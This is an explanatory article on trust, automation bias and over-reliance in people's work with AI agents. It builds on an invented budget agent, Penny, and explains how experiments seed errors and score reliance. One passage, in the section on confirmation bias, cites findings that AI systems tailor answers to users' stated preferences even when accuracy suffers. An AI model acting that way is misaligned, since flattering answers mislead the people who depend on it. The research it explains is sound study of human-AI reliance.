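# Trust and over-reliance when people work with AI agents, and how cognitive bias is measured

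## AI agents as co-workers, and the meaning of trust, reliance and bias

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal from a person and works toward it in steps such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. Companies give such agents names, job titles and accounts in their employees' chat channels and folders, and some list them on their organisation charts. Researchers study what people who work with agents check, accept and take credit for. They draw on the psychology of cognitive bias and on studies of automation in cockpits, ships and factories that go back to the 1970s.

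In this invented example, a company's training department has an agent named Penny, whose profile describes it as a budget analyst. The manager asks in the team's chat channel for next year's budget. Penny opens the shared folder, reads last year's spreadsheet, a staff list and nine supplier quotes, and builds a new sheet with forty lines, all without anyone watching. Fifty minutes later, Penny posts a message in the channel saying that the draft is in the folder, the total is £412,000, up 3% on last year, and the travel line needs a second look. The manager reads the summary, looks at travel, asks one question, gets a clear answer within seconds and signs. However, one of the quotes, £60,000 for venue hire, excluded the 20% sales tax, and Penny entered it without adding the tax. The budget is therefore £12,000 short, and the true rise is 6%.

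Penny is a socially interactive agent, an AI system that works through conversation and other social signals, such as a name, a voice, a role or turn-taking. A plain script could have produced the same forty lines without these signals. They matter because people respond to computers partly as they respond to each other. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, makes this point and cites experiments in which dominant users liked software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Current agents can use a much wider range of language. In *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026) suspect that fluent and confident answers strengthen authority bias, the habit of deferring to sources that seem sure of themselves,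 but they pose this as a research question, not a finding.

The folder and the channel together make up a shared workspace, a setting in which people and agents see and change the same documents, code, data or objects while they communicate. This differs from a typical experiment on machine advice, where a person looks at a case, such as an X-ray, sees the machine's suggestion and decides. Penny acted first, so the manager never formed her own estimate to compare with the £412,000. It also worked out of sight, so she could not see it enter the venue quote incorrectly. In the finished work it handed over, the wrong line looks exactly like the other thirty-nine. To find it, she would have had to open the quotes, which is much of the work she had delegated. Work in a shared space also depends on common ground, the beliefs, goals and references that collaborators know they share. If the manager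 writes "the usual venue", she assumes that Penny's files refer to the building she has in mind.

Use of AI in general is easier to count than use of agents. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which tracks a random sample of workers. Gallup's nearest figure for agents is for automation. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 16% of the employees who used AI at work used it for automation, which comes to about 8% of all employees. This is a rough proxy because it will include some automation that involves no agent and leave out some agents used for coding, which Gallup counts separately. Adoption of agents is more advanced at software firms and among technical staff. *Workplace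 AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Use of agents at work had risen sharply within a year, but most organisations still limited what the agents could do alone.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 US adults about 45 tasks from work and daily life, found that respondents preferred to let AI do large parts of a task while a human kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Penny's manager has this arrangement, and its value depends on what she does before she signs.

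### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "she trusts Penny" can mean that she thinks well of Penny, that she is willing to depend on it, or that she signed without looking. Lee and See separate these meanings. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They place trust in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs (Penny's last few reports were accurate) shape an attitude (confidence in Penny), the attitude shapes an intention (to approve the budget today), and the intention leads to behaviour (the signature) if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour in this sequence, the observable act of using or following what an agent does or advises.

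Some researchers define trust as an attitude and others as an intention. The most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. In Wisniewski and colleagues' example of satellite navigation, the attitude is thinking that the system will probably get you there on time, and the intention is being willing to take its route. Lee and See keep trust separate from behaviour because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. A researcher who calls the behaviour itself "trust" can no longer ask how much of it trust explains.

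Trustworthiness belongs to the agent. It is what Penny can in fact do, on this task, with these files.

Any of the three can be high while another is low. The manager may trust Penny a great deal and still build the budget by hand, because giving it access to the supplier files would take longer than doing the sums. Lee and See note that operators leave automation switched off for this kind of reason even when they trust it. The manager may also doubt the draft and sign it anyway because the finance office closes in ten minutes. She may distrust Penny because she remembers the one month when it confused two suppliers, even though it is right on nearly every line. Or she may come to trust it more because its messages are prompt and clear, while its handling of tax stays as bad as it was on the first day.

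Lee and See argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which means that people trust automation as much as its capability warrants. On their graph, capability is on the horizontal axis and trust is on the vertical axis, so calibrated trust lies along the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned while the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Below the diagonal is distrust, which tends to lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. More trust is therefore not better in itself, and a company that tries to raise its employees' trust in Penny could make things worse.

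Lee and See also use "resolution" for how precisely trust follows differences in capability. If an update makes Penny much less accurate and the manager's confidence barely changes, resolution is poor. "Functional specificity" means that trust varies by function, so the manager relies on Penny's addition but checks its tax treatment. "Temporal specificity" means that trust changes over time with the situation, so she checks more carefully in the week when a supplier changes the layout of its quotes. A manager with only one overall opinion of Penny, even a fair one, will check some work too much and other work too little.

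In the same scheme, people base such opinions on three kinds of information: performance (what the agent has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. In the budget scene, the manager sees almost nothing but performance, and only as much of it as the summary includes. She can't see the fifty minutes of process unless she opens a log. Lee and See observe that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, and an agent designed to work alone and report afterwards puts people in that position.

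### Four cases

Suppose the agent gets a line in the budget either right or wrong, and the manager either follows the agent or overrules it.

| | Manager follows the agent | Manager overrules the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | Appropriate reliance: she keeps a correct travel figure of £38,000 | Under-reliance: she cuts the £38,000 to £30,000 and the team overspends |
| **Agent is wrong** | Over-reliance: she signs off the venue at £60,000 | Appropriate reliance: she opens the quote and enters £72,000 |

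Over-reliance means following the agent when it is wrong and the person could have done better without it. If the manager would have misread the same quote herself, she did not over-rely on Penny, even though Penny's error cost the company £12,000. Under-reliance requires that the person was wrong to reject the agent. Overruling a wrong figure does not guarantee a right one, since the manager might replace £60,000 with £65,000.

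The table classifies outcomes, which show little about how carefully people checked the agent's work. If thirty-nine lines are right and one is wrong, a manager who signs without opening the file is counted as relying appropriately on thirty-nine of the forty. With an agent this accurate, careless and careful people look nearly the same until something goes wrong. Researchers therefore add their own mistakes, known as seeded errors, to an agent's work and compute scores from how people treat the right and wrong lines.

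Some decisions do not fit the table because they have no correct answer to compare with, such as whether to spend the last £20,000 on leadership courses or on language lessons. If the manager goes with Penny's ranking there, this is called deferral, which means letting the agent's preference settle a decision, whether or not a right answer exists.

### How people end up in the wrong cell

Cognitive biases are systematic tendencies to depart from rational judgement. They come from mental shortcuts that usually work well and that people need because their attention, memory and time are limited. For example, a manager who checked every quote behind every report would gain little from having an agent. Pareek and colleagues count more than 180 documented biases, a handful of which recur in research on AI.

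Automation bias, the central one, means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, in place of one's own checking. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, Penny's message mentioned travel, so the manager looked at travel and never opened the venue quote. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. This would have happened if Penny had proposed deleting one of two first-aid courses as a duplicate and the manager had deleted it, even though a staff list on her screen showed two sites that each needed one. Both kinds occurred with older automation in aviation and in monitoring tasks, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find that automation bias persists with newer AI tools. They describe a randomised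 experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort and when they had a more favourable attitude toward AI. The effort result should worry anyone who receives finished work, because checking it is the part that takes the most effort.

Complacency is monitoring a machine too little because it has usually worked. After eleven accurate monthly reports, the manager has stopped opening the source files. Complacency concerns attention over time, while automation bias concerns how much weight a person gives the machine's output in a decision, but the two overlap so much that some researchers would merge them. Both differ from having a trusting nature. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people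 who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect.

Anchoring is relying too heavily on the first piece of information. The manager sees £412,000 before she has thought about costs, and any later doubts shift her estimate by only a few thousand pounds. First impressions of the agent can have the same effect, so that a flawless first month influences how she judges its work in the sixth.

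Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that fits what one already believes, and to interpret information accordingly. The manager expects a small rise, so she asks Penny why costs have held steady and does not ask whether any line is too low. A conversational agent can make this bias worse than a spreadsheet would. Bengio and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems often fit their answers to the user's stated preferences, even when that makes the answers less accurate. Penny is therefore likely to give the manager a plausible explanation of steady costs.

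Algorithm aversion, by contrast, leads to under-reliance. It means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. The manager shows it when she cuts the correct travel figure to £30,000 but would have left it alone had a junior colleague written it. People also tend to forgive a machine's errors less readily than a human's, so discovering the missing tax might turn her from someone who checks too little into someone who rejects good figures. The evidence for aversion is mixed. In some studies people prefer the algorithm's advice to a person's, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. People also accept algorithms more easily for routine and technical work than for moral or personal judgements. The same manager could accept Penny's travel costs without checking them and refuse to look at its list of which employees deserve a place on the leadership course.

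## How an experiment detects and scores over-reliance

Ordinary work rarely shows whether someone over-relied on an agent. Nobody at Penny's company knows that the venue line is wrong, or what the manager would have decided without Penny. Experimenters therefore set tasks whose answers they know, and observe or estimate what people would have decided without help. Each method changes how people behave, so a study's numbers depend on its design.

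### Design choices

Researchers usually start by planting errors at a known rate. If they alter eight of the forty lines in Penny's budget and give the sheet to a few hundred managers, they can count how many of the eight errors each manager leaves in place. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends planted errors for studies of language models in particular, because fluent text makes it hard for people to tell whether the content is correct. Researchers can then plot how often people rely on the output against how often it is right, and record whether people check it.

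The agent's errors must be ones that people can detect. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which follow no pattern. If all of an agent's errors were random and undetectable, people would do best to always follow it if it beat them on average and never follow it otherwise, so the experiment could not show how well they judge individual cases. Errors can also be so obvious that nobody falls for them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people did a hard maze task with explanations that made the AI's mistakes very easy to spot. Over-reliance kept falling and the researchers found no floor, although only 15 or 16 people saw each of the new explanations. An over-reliance rate therefore depends partly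 on how hard the researchers made the errors to detect.

The rate of seeded mistakes can also change how carefully people check. A manager who finds two mistakes in the first ten lines will probably check the other thirty more carefully than she would at work, where Penny is nearly always right. A realistic rate avoids this, but researchers then need many more participants to collect the same number of wrong lines.

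Seeding an error in the AI's advice does not show what the person would have done alone. The judge-advisor design, which psychologists developed in the 1990s to study advice between people, records this by having the participant, or judge, answer before seeing the advice and again afterward. Schemmer and colleagues use it because, without a first answer, nobody can distinguish a person whom the AI persuaded from one who agreed with it all along. They add that it matters ethically whether the AI led someone away from a right answer or the person could not have solved the case anyway. The design is now close to standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them people decided first and could revise after seeing the advice.

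However, asking people for an answer first changes how they use the advice, because it makes them work on every case and gives them a position to defend. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction together with the case, and the other made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The original paper reported no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing which predictions to follow. Asking for an answer first may therefore reduce the over-reliance it is meant to measure, so the results probably slightly understate over-reliance in workplaces where the agent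 goes first. The design is also poorly suited to a task as large as a whole budget, since a manager who had already built her own would not need Penny's.

One way around this is to have a separate group do the task without advice. This shows how well people do alone on average and leaves the advised group undisturbed, but the researcher no longer knows what any one advised person would have said alone about a given case. Another way is to have participants go through all the cases alone and later go through them again with advice, as in an example that Guo and colleagues use to explain their method. This keeps the first answers, but people may remember them or improve with practice.

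Even in a judge-advisor experiment, a person may change her answer simply because she considered the question a second time. Researchers can rule this out by randomising the agent's advice. Suppose participants must decide whether a supplier's price includes sales tax, and each is randomly shown Penny answering yes or no. If 80% of those shown yes and 45% of those shown no end up answering yes, the advice moved final answers by 35 percentage points. The calculation doesn't require a right answer, so it can also detect deferral, and a trial with experts has used a randomised lean for that purpose. However, random advice on a yes-or-no question is right only half the time, far less often than a useful agent's, and participants who notice will stop listening. A researcher can reduce this problem by randomising only a few cases among many ordinary ones. She also has to write equally good reasons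 for both answers, or she will confuse the effect of the advice with the quality of the argument. This kind of control is easiest with a simulated AI. In Raees and Papangelis's review, seven experiments used one and 15 ran a real model.

In another design, all participants check the same forty budget lines, but researchers tell half of them that an AI agent prepared the budget and the other half that a colleague did. Any difference in how many errors the two groups find therefore comes from what they believe about the source. Researchers use this design to test whether an agent's name or job title changes how people check. The result does not predict what would happen if a company replaced a colleague with an agent, because the agent's drafts would also read differently, arrive faster and contain other mistakes. The result is weaker still if participants don't believe the label or guess what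 the study is about.

Finally, researchers can pay for accuracy. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for money, and about half of the papers acknowledged this as a limitation. Participants on a fixed fee have good reason to accept every suggestion and finish early. A bonus for each right answer, such as 50 cents, gives them a reason to check, and it also defines what counts as a good decision. But it biases the result toward less over-reliance, because people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them, as Raees and Papangelis note. With a flat bonus, participants also lose the same amount for every error. In the budget example, the manager isn't paid by the line, and missing £12,000 of tax is much worse than sending one supplier a needless query.

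### Scores for one hundred decisions

A hypothetical experiment shows how the usual scores work. The manager decides whether each of 100 quotes includes sales tax in its price. She answers, sees Penny's answer, and answers again. Penny is right in 80 cases, and the manager's first answer is right in 70. Their errors are independent, so both are right in 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 cases. The other combinations are calculated the same way.

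| First answer and advice | Cases | What the manager does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | Keeps her answer | 56 |
| Manager wrong, Penny right | 24 | Switches in 18, holds firm in 6 | 18 |
| Manager right, Penny wrong | 14 | Switches in 8, holds firm in 6 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 6 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

She never changes her answer when Penny agrees with it. On a yes-or-no question, their first answers differ only when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 24 + 14 = 38 cases.

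The agreement and switch rates below follow *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people who overestimate their own competence. The last two measures come from Schemmer and colleagues.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the agent's ÷ all cases | 88/100 = 88% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the agent's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 26/38 = 68% |
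| Accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all cases | 80/100 = 80% |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 14/20 = 70% |
| Under-reliance rate | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 6/80 = 7.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the agent right | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the agent wrong | 6/14 = 0.43 |

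The 88% agreement rate overstates how much the manager relied on Penny, because in 62 of those 88 cases she had already reached the same answer herself. Her accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with Penny's help, which a company might report as a success, but she would also have scored 80% by copying all of Penny's answers without opening any quotes.

The over-reliance rate of 70% also needs care, because it includes the six cases in which she made the same mistake before she saw the advice. If over-reliance requires that the person could have done better alone, only the eight switches from right to wrong count, and the rate is 8 of 14, or 57%, which equals one minus relative self-reliance. The formula Raees and Papangelis print divides the same eight cases by all 38 initial disagreements, which gives 21%. The same person's behaviour can therefore yield 70%, 57% or 21%, so over-reliance rates from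 two papers can't be compared without checking the denominators.

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, because if she then keeps that answer, there is no way to tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If both were wrong and she then reaches the right answer, they consider this more collaboration than reliance. They report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together because either one is easy to maximise alone. A person who always switches to the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a person who never switches scores the reverse.

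The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed people similar examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case. Relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The examples apparently made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which would not have been apparent from accuracy alone. Both ranges are wide, so the size of the effects is very uncertain.

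*Beyond AI advice* (2026) contains a formula that relates the two scores to accuracy. For the manager, it gives 56 + (24 × 0.75) + (14 × 0.43) = 80. Because 24 is larger than 14, getting better at taking Penny's good advice would raise the manager's accuracy more than an equal improvement in resisting her bad advice. These weights would change with a weaker agent or a better manager, so the relative effect of the two scores on accuracy isn't fixed.

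For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the manager first estimates that the venue will cost £80,000, sees Penny's estimate of £60,000 and settles on £65,000. Her weight of advice is −15 ÷ −20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that a person ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway towards it and 1 that she adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would make it infinite for someone who ignores the advice.) The measure is undefined when the first answer and the advice are the same, and it shows how far people moved, not how far they should have moved. The true cost was £72,000, so the ideal weight here was 0.4. The manager's estimate went from £8,000 too high to £7,000 too low.

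### Sensitivity and criterion

A person can accept wrong advice because she cannot tell that it is wrong, or because she rejects advice only when she is very sure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates the two. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for tests of how well job candidates work with AI, applies it to checking. A wrong statement is the signal. Correcting it is a hit, and changing a true statement is a false alarm. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

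sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and smaller proportions become negative.

The same formulas work for rejecting advice. The manager rejects 6 of Penny's 20 wrong answers, so H is 0.30 and z(H) is −0.52. She rejects 6 of the 80 right ones, so F is 0.075 and z(F) is −1.44. Her sensitivity is about 0.9 and her criterion about 1.0. A sensitivity of zero would mean she rejected right and wrong advice equally often. A criterion above zero means she leans toward accepting advice. *Beyond AI advice* scores acceptance instead of rejection, so the same lean gives a negative criterion there.

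Part of her sensitivity has little to do with judging Penny. She never rejects an answer she already shares, and most of the shared answers are right, so her own knowledge of tax lowers her false alarms before she weighs any advice. On the 38 disagreements alone, her sensitivity is only about 0.5. A manager who tossed a coin at every disagreement would still score about 0.65 on the full hundred. Schemmer and colleagues excluded cases of agreement because of this problem, which occurs whenever someone computes sensitivity without recording the person's first answer.

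Two people with equal accuracy can still have different criteria. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection to look for such differences between kinds of decision support. People who used hypothesis-driven support, which helps them weigh the options without recommending one, had thresholds for accepting evidence similar to those of people without AI. These thresholds apply to the case itself (is this a match?), whereas the manager's criterion is a threshold for trusting the advice. A system could shift one type of threshold without shifting the other.

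Sensitivity is hard to estimate from only a few seeded errors. If a report contains four and someone catches none, H is zero and z(H) is minus infinity. The usual remedy adds one half to the count and one to the total, so none of four becomes 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.10. The result then depends heavily on the correction, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating sensitivity over several tasks.

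It also gives a formula for the best threshold. A person should reject a statement when the evidence she sees is at least β times as likely if the statement is wrong as if it is right, where

β = (probability right ÷ probability wrong) × (value of leaving a true statement + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

If finding an error matters as much as leaving a correct line alone, and Penny is right in 80 of 100 cases, β is 4. If Penny is wrong on only one line in forty, β is 39, and the manager should want much stronger evidence before she overrules a line. If, at that lower error rate, finding an error matters ten times as much as leaving a correct line alone, β drops to about 4. By this standard, over-reliance means having a threshold for accepting Penny's work that is too lenient for the stakes, and a high acceptance rate alone does not prove it. The formula also raises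 a concern about seeding errors in an experiment, because a participant who adapts sensibly to one error in five will behave differently than she does in her usual work.

### When following wrong advice is rational

Suppose the manager could not tell which of the 38 disagreements Penny had got right. Penny is right in 24 of them, so the manager's best policy would be to follow it every time. She would get 80 answers right, the most she could expect, yet her over-reliance rate would be 100%. Guo and colleagues object to the standard definition because it judges each decision by whether the advice turned out to be wrong, which the person did not know when she decided.

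Their alternative starts from the reliance level, the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. The manager's is 26/38, or 68%. They compare her with an imaginary rational person who sees the case and both answers, knows exactly what this information implies, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. Someone over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the rational person's and under-relies if it is lower.

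They measure the loss in points or money, using four quantities. The baseline is the better score from two simple policies, always following the AI and always following oneself. For the manager it is 80. The benchmark is the rational person's score. If the quotes contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the rational person switches in 24 of the 38 disagreements (63%) and scores 56 + 24 + 14 = 94. The third quantity is the best score anyone could reach at the manager's reliance level. She switched 26 times, and the best score with 26 switches is 92, which comes from switching in all 24 cases where Penny is right and two where it is wrong. The fourth is her actual score, 80.

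The distance from 94 to 80 then splits into two parts, each divided by the 14 points between benchmark and baseline:

reliance loss = (94 − 92) ÷ 14 = 0.14

discrimination loss = (92 − 80) ÷ 14 = 0.86

One seventh of the manager's shortfall comes from following Penny slightly too often, and the rest comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Telling her to be more sceptical could therefore lower her accuracy. In the standard signal detection model, a manager with her present ability to tell good advice from bad, but no bias toward accepting or rejecting it, would follow about 12 of the 20 wrong answers instead of her 14, and would be about 79% accurate instead of 80%. Her accuracy would be highest with a lower threshold for accepting advice than she has now. She would then follow about 17 of the 20 wrong answers and get between 80 and 81 cases right. *Beyond AI advice* similarly finds that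 a neutral threshold works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that one favouring acceptance works best when the AI is better. To improve her accuracy by much, she would have to get better at recognising Penny's mistakes.

The manager follows Penny too often compared with someone who has perfect information, but too seldom compared with the best she could do with her own limited ability to judge quotes. The benchmark therefore has to reflect how much a person could have learned from the material, which is hard to estimate. When every case is a different text, a calculation that treats the experimental data as the whole truth in effect gives the rational person all the answers. Guo and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and let the rational person know only how each group tends to turn out. Some of the 0.86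 may thus reflect information that no human could have extracted from a quote. The method also assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not cover a manager who settles on a figure in between.

Applying the split to real experiments changes what one would try next. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people working with an AI on law school admission questions did better than people or the AI alone, and that explanations brought no further gain. They suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirm that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong recommendations, which information about where the AI tends to fail would address more directly than a general warning. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to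 spot fake hotel reviews, and found a different problem. The AI was so much better than the participants that their own answers added almost nothing, and even a rational person would barely have beaten the AI alone. A study like that can show whether people defer enough to a better system, but it can show little about whether they can usefully correct one.

### Work with no single answer to accept

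Everything so far assumes that the agent gives one answer and the person accepts or rejects it. A manager with Penny's forty-line draft might keep the layout, rewrite three lines, question a fourth and unknowingly adopt the assumption that prices will stay flat. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that agreement and switch rates don't work as measures of reliance in such cases, because people may rely on part of an output and reject the rest, and because the agent's influence builds up over many turns of a conversation.

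One proposed approach is to measure how much of the agent's draft survives in the final version. Edit distance counts the changes between the two, and semantic similarity measures compare the meaning of their sentences and paragraphs. Researchers can also follow a conversation turn by turn to see whether an early suggestion anchors later choices. These methods measure how much people adopt from the agent, but not whether they should have adopted it. For example, a manager who rightly leaves a perfect draft unchanged gets the same edit distance as one who leaves a bad draft unchanged. Researchers can tell them apart by seeding errors in the draft and scoring each one separately. They can also log which sources people open, to see whether a manager who left a correct line alone had checked it.

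For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes, in some cases days or weeks later. They define over-reliance as using the model and failing to reach one's goal, and under-reliance as not using the model and failing when it would have led to success. This definition extends the idea to advice on careers or relationships, where there is no answer key. But it overcounts over-reliance, because people miss goals for many reasons and some would have failed without the model too. Researchers would still need a comparison group that works without the model.

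### Effects that change with repeated exposure

Most experiments last for one session, but the manager works with Penny every month. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes as people keep using a tool. The paper defines four effects at a given time. The accuracy figures in this table are invented and refer to the sixth month of a trial.

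| Effect | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | People using the agent for the first time, minus people who have never had it | 78% − 70% = +8 points |
| Habituation | People who have used it since the first month, minus first-time users | 74% − 78% = −4 points |
| Global | People who have used it since the first month, minus people who have never had it | 74% − 70% = +4 points |
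| Skilling | People who have just lost it after using it until now, minus people who have never had it | 66% − 70% = −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Most trials estimate only the global effect, which here would show a gain of four points but not the loss of half the original benefit. An immediate gain may shrink because people have begun to accept everything or because they have begun to ignore the agent, and these problems call for opposite remedies. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which has happened. Computing relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance each month would also help, since growing acceptance raises the first and lowers the second. A negative skilling effect means that people now make worse decisions alone than they would have if they had never used the agent.

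Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four. It randomly assigns some people to have the tool throughout, some never to have it, some to receive it later at staggered times, and some to start with it and lose it at staggered times. In any month after the first, the trial therefore includes new users, long-term users, people who have just lost the tool and people who have never had it.

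A common alternative flips a coin for every decision, so that the same doctor sees the tool's recommendation for one patient and not for the next. This gives a biased estimate of the global effect if exposure carries over from one case to another, because no one in the trial is either a full-time user or a complete stranger to the tool. Wang and Baiocchi work out the bias for a simple model of growing automation bias, in which each exposure makes people more likely to agree with the tool later. In a long trial it approaches

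−(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

where p is the share of decisions with help, a is the tool's accuracy and b is the strength of the carry-over. With help on half the decisions, a tool that is right 80% of the time and a carry-over of 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06, or six percentage points. It may seem odd that automation bias produces a benefit here. In the model, people's agreement does not depend on whether the tool is right, so agreeing more often with a tool that is usually right improves their decisions on average.

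The double wedge removes this bias but needs many people, because only some of them contribute to each comparison. In the simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than the coin flip only with more than about 175 decision-makers when the carry-over was 0.2, and more than about 3,700 when it was 0.05. Few companies could run the larger trial. The method also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout and gives one discrete recommendation at a time. If an agent remembers the manager's corrections and adapts to her preferences, it changes while she does. Wang and Baiocchi leave separating the agent's changes from the manager's to future work.

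## What questionnaires about trust and teamwork measure

To measure over-reliance, a researcher has to plant errors, record people's first answers and watch what they do. A questionnaire takes much less work, and an attitude such as trust is hard to measure any other way. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI by questionnaire. If Penny's company sent a questionnaire to every manager, it would learn how comfortable they feel with Penny, but perhaps little about which of them would have noticed the missing tax.

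### How researchers build and test a scale

A questionnaire scale consists of statements, called items, that people rate, for instance from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). Researchers draft items from a theory or older scales and collect ratings from people who have used or watched an agent. They then discard the items that work badly and average the ratings of the rest into a score.

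Averaging the items on a scale makes sense only if they measure the same thing. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. If managers who find Penny dependable also tend to find it honest, a single underlying attitude, or factor, may explain both ratings. If the two ratings vary separately, the scale needs two scores. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to estimate the number of factors, and confirmatory factor analysis to test how closely a proposed structure reproduces the correlations in the data. Two common indices of this fit are CFI and RMSEA. CFI should be above 0.90, or 0.95 by a stricter standard. RMSEA measures misfit, so it should be below 0.10, or 0.06 by a stricter standard.

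A scale also has to be reliable, which here means that its items agree with each other. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with similar variances and an average correlation of r,

alpha = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If the average correlation between items is 0.5, a three-item scale has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.75 and a twelve-item scale has an alpha of 0.92. Researchers generally want at least 0.7 or 0.8. A scale made up of twelve nearly identical questions will easily reach that, so a high alpha does not prove that the items measure trust.

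Evidence that a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure (its validity) has to come from outside the questionnaire. Scores should be higher for a good agent than for a bad one, and they should correlate more strongly with closely related attitudes than with distantly related ones. For research on over-reliance, scores should also predict what people do, but the validation studies below do not test this.

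### Trust and distrust

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the trust questionnaire that AI researchers now use most, though it was written for automation in general. People rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five are negative, for example that the person is wary of the system or expects its actions to do harm. Seven are positive, for example that the person is confident in the system, finds it dependable or thinks it has integrity. Trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95 in the original data, so Jian and colleagues treated them as opposite ends of one scale. Many later researchers have therefore reversed the scores on the negative statements and averaged all twelve.

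Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust are separate factors by showing 1,485 US adults a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In one video the AI performed well, and in the other it failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave answers such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A single factor fitted the ratings poorly (CFI 0.89, RMSEA 0.16). Separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better (0.95 and 0.10), although the RMSEA was marginal even by a lenient standard. The two scores correlated at −0.70, and their alphas were 0.94 and 0.88.

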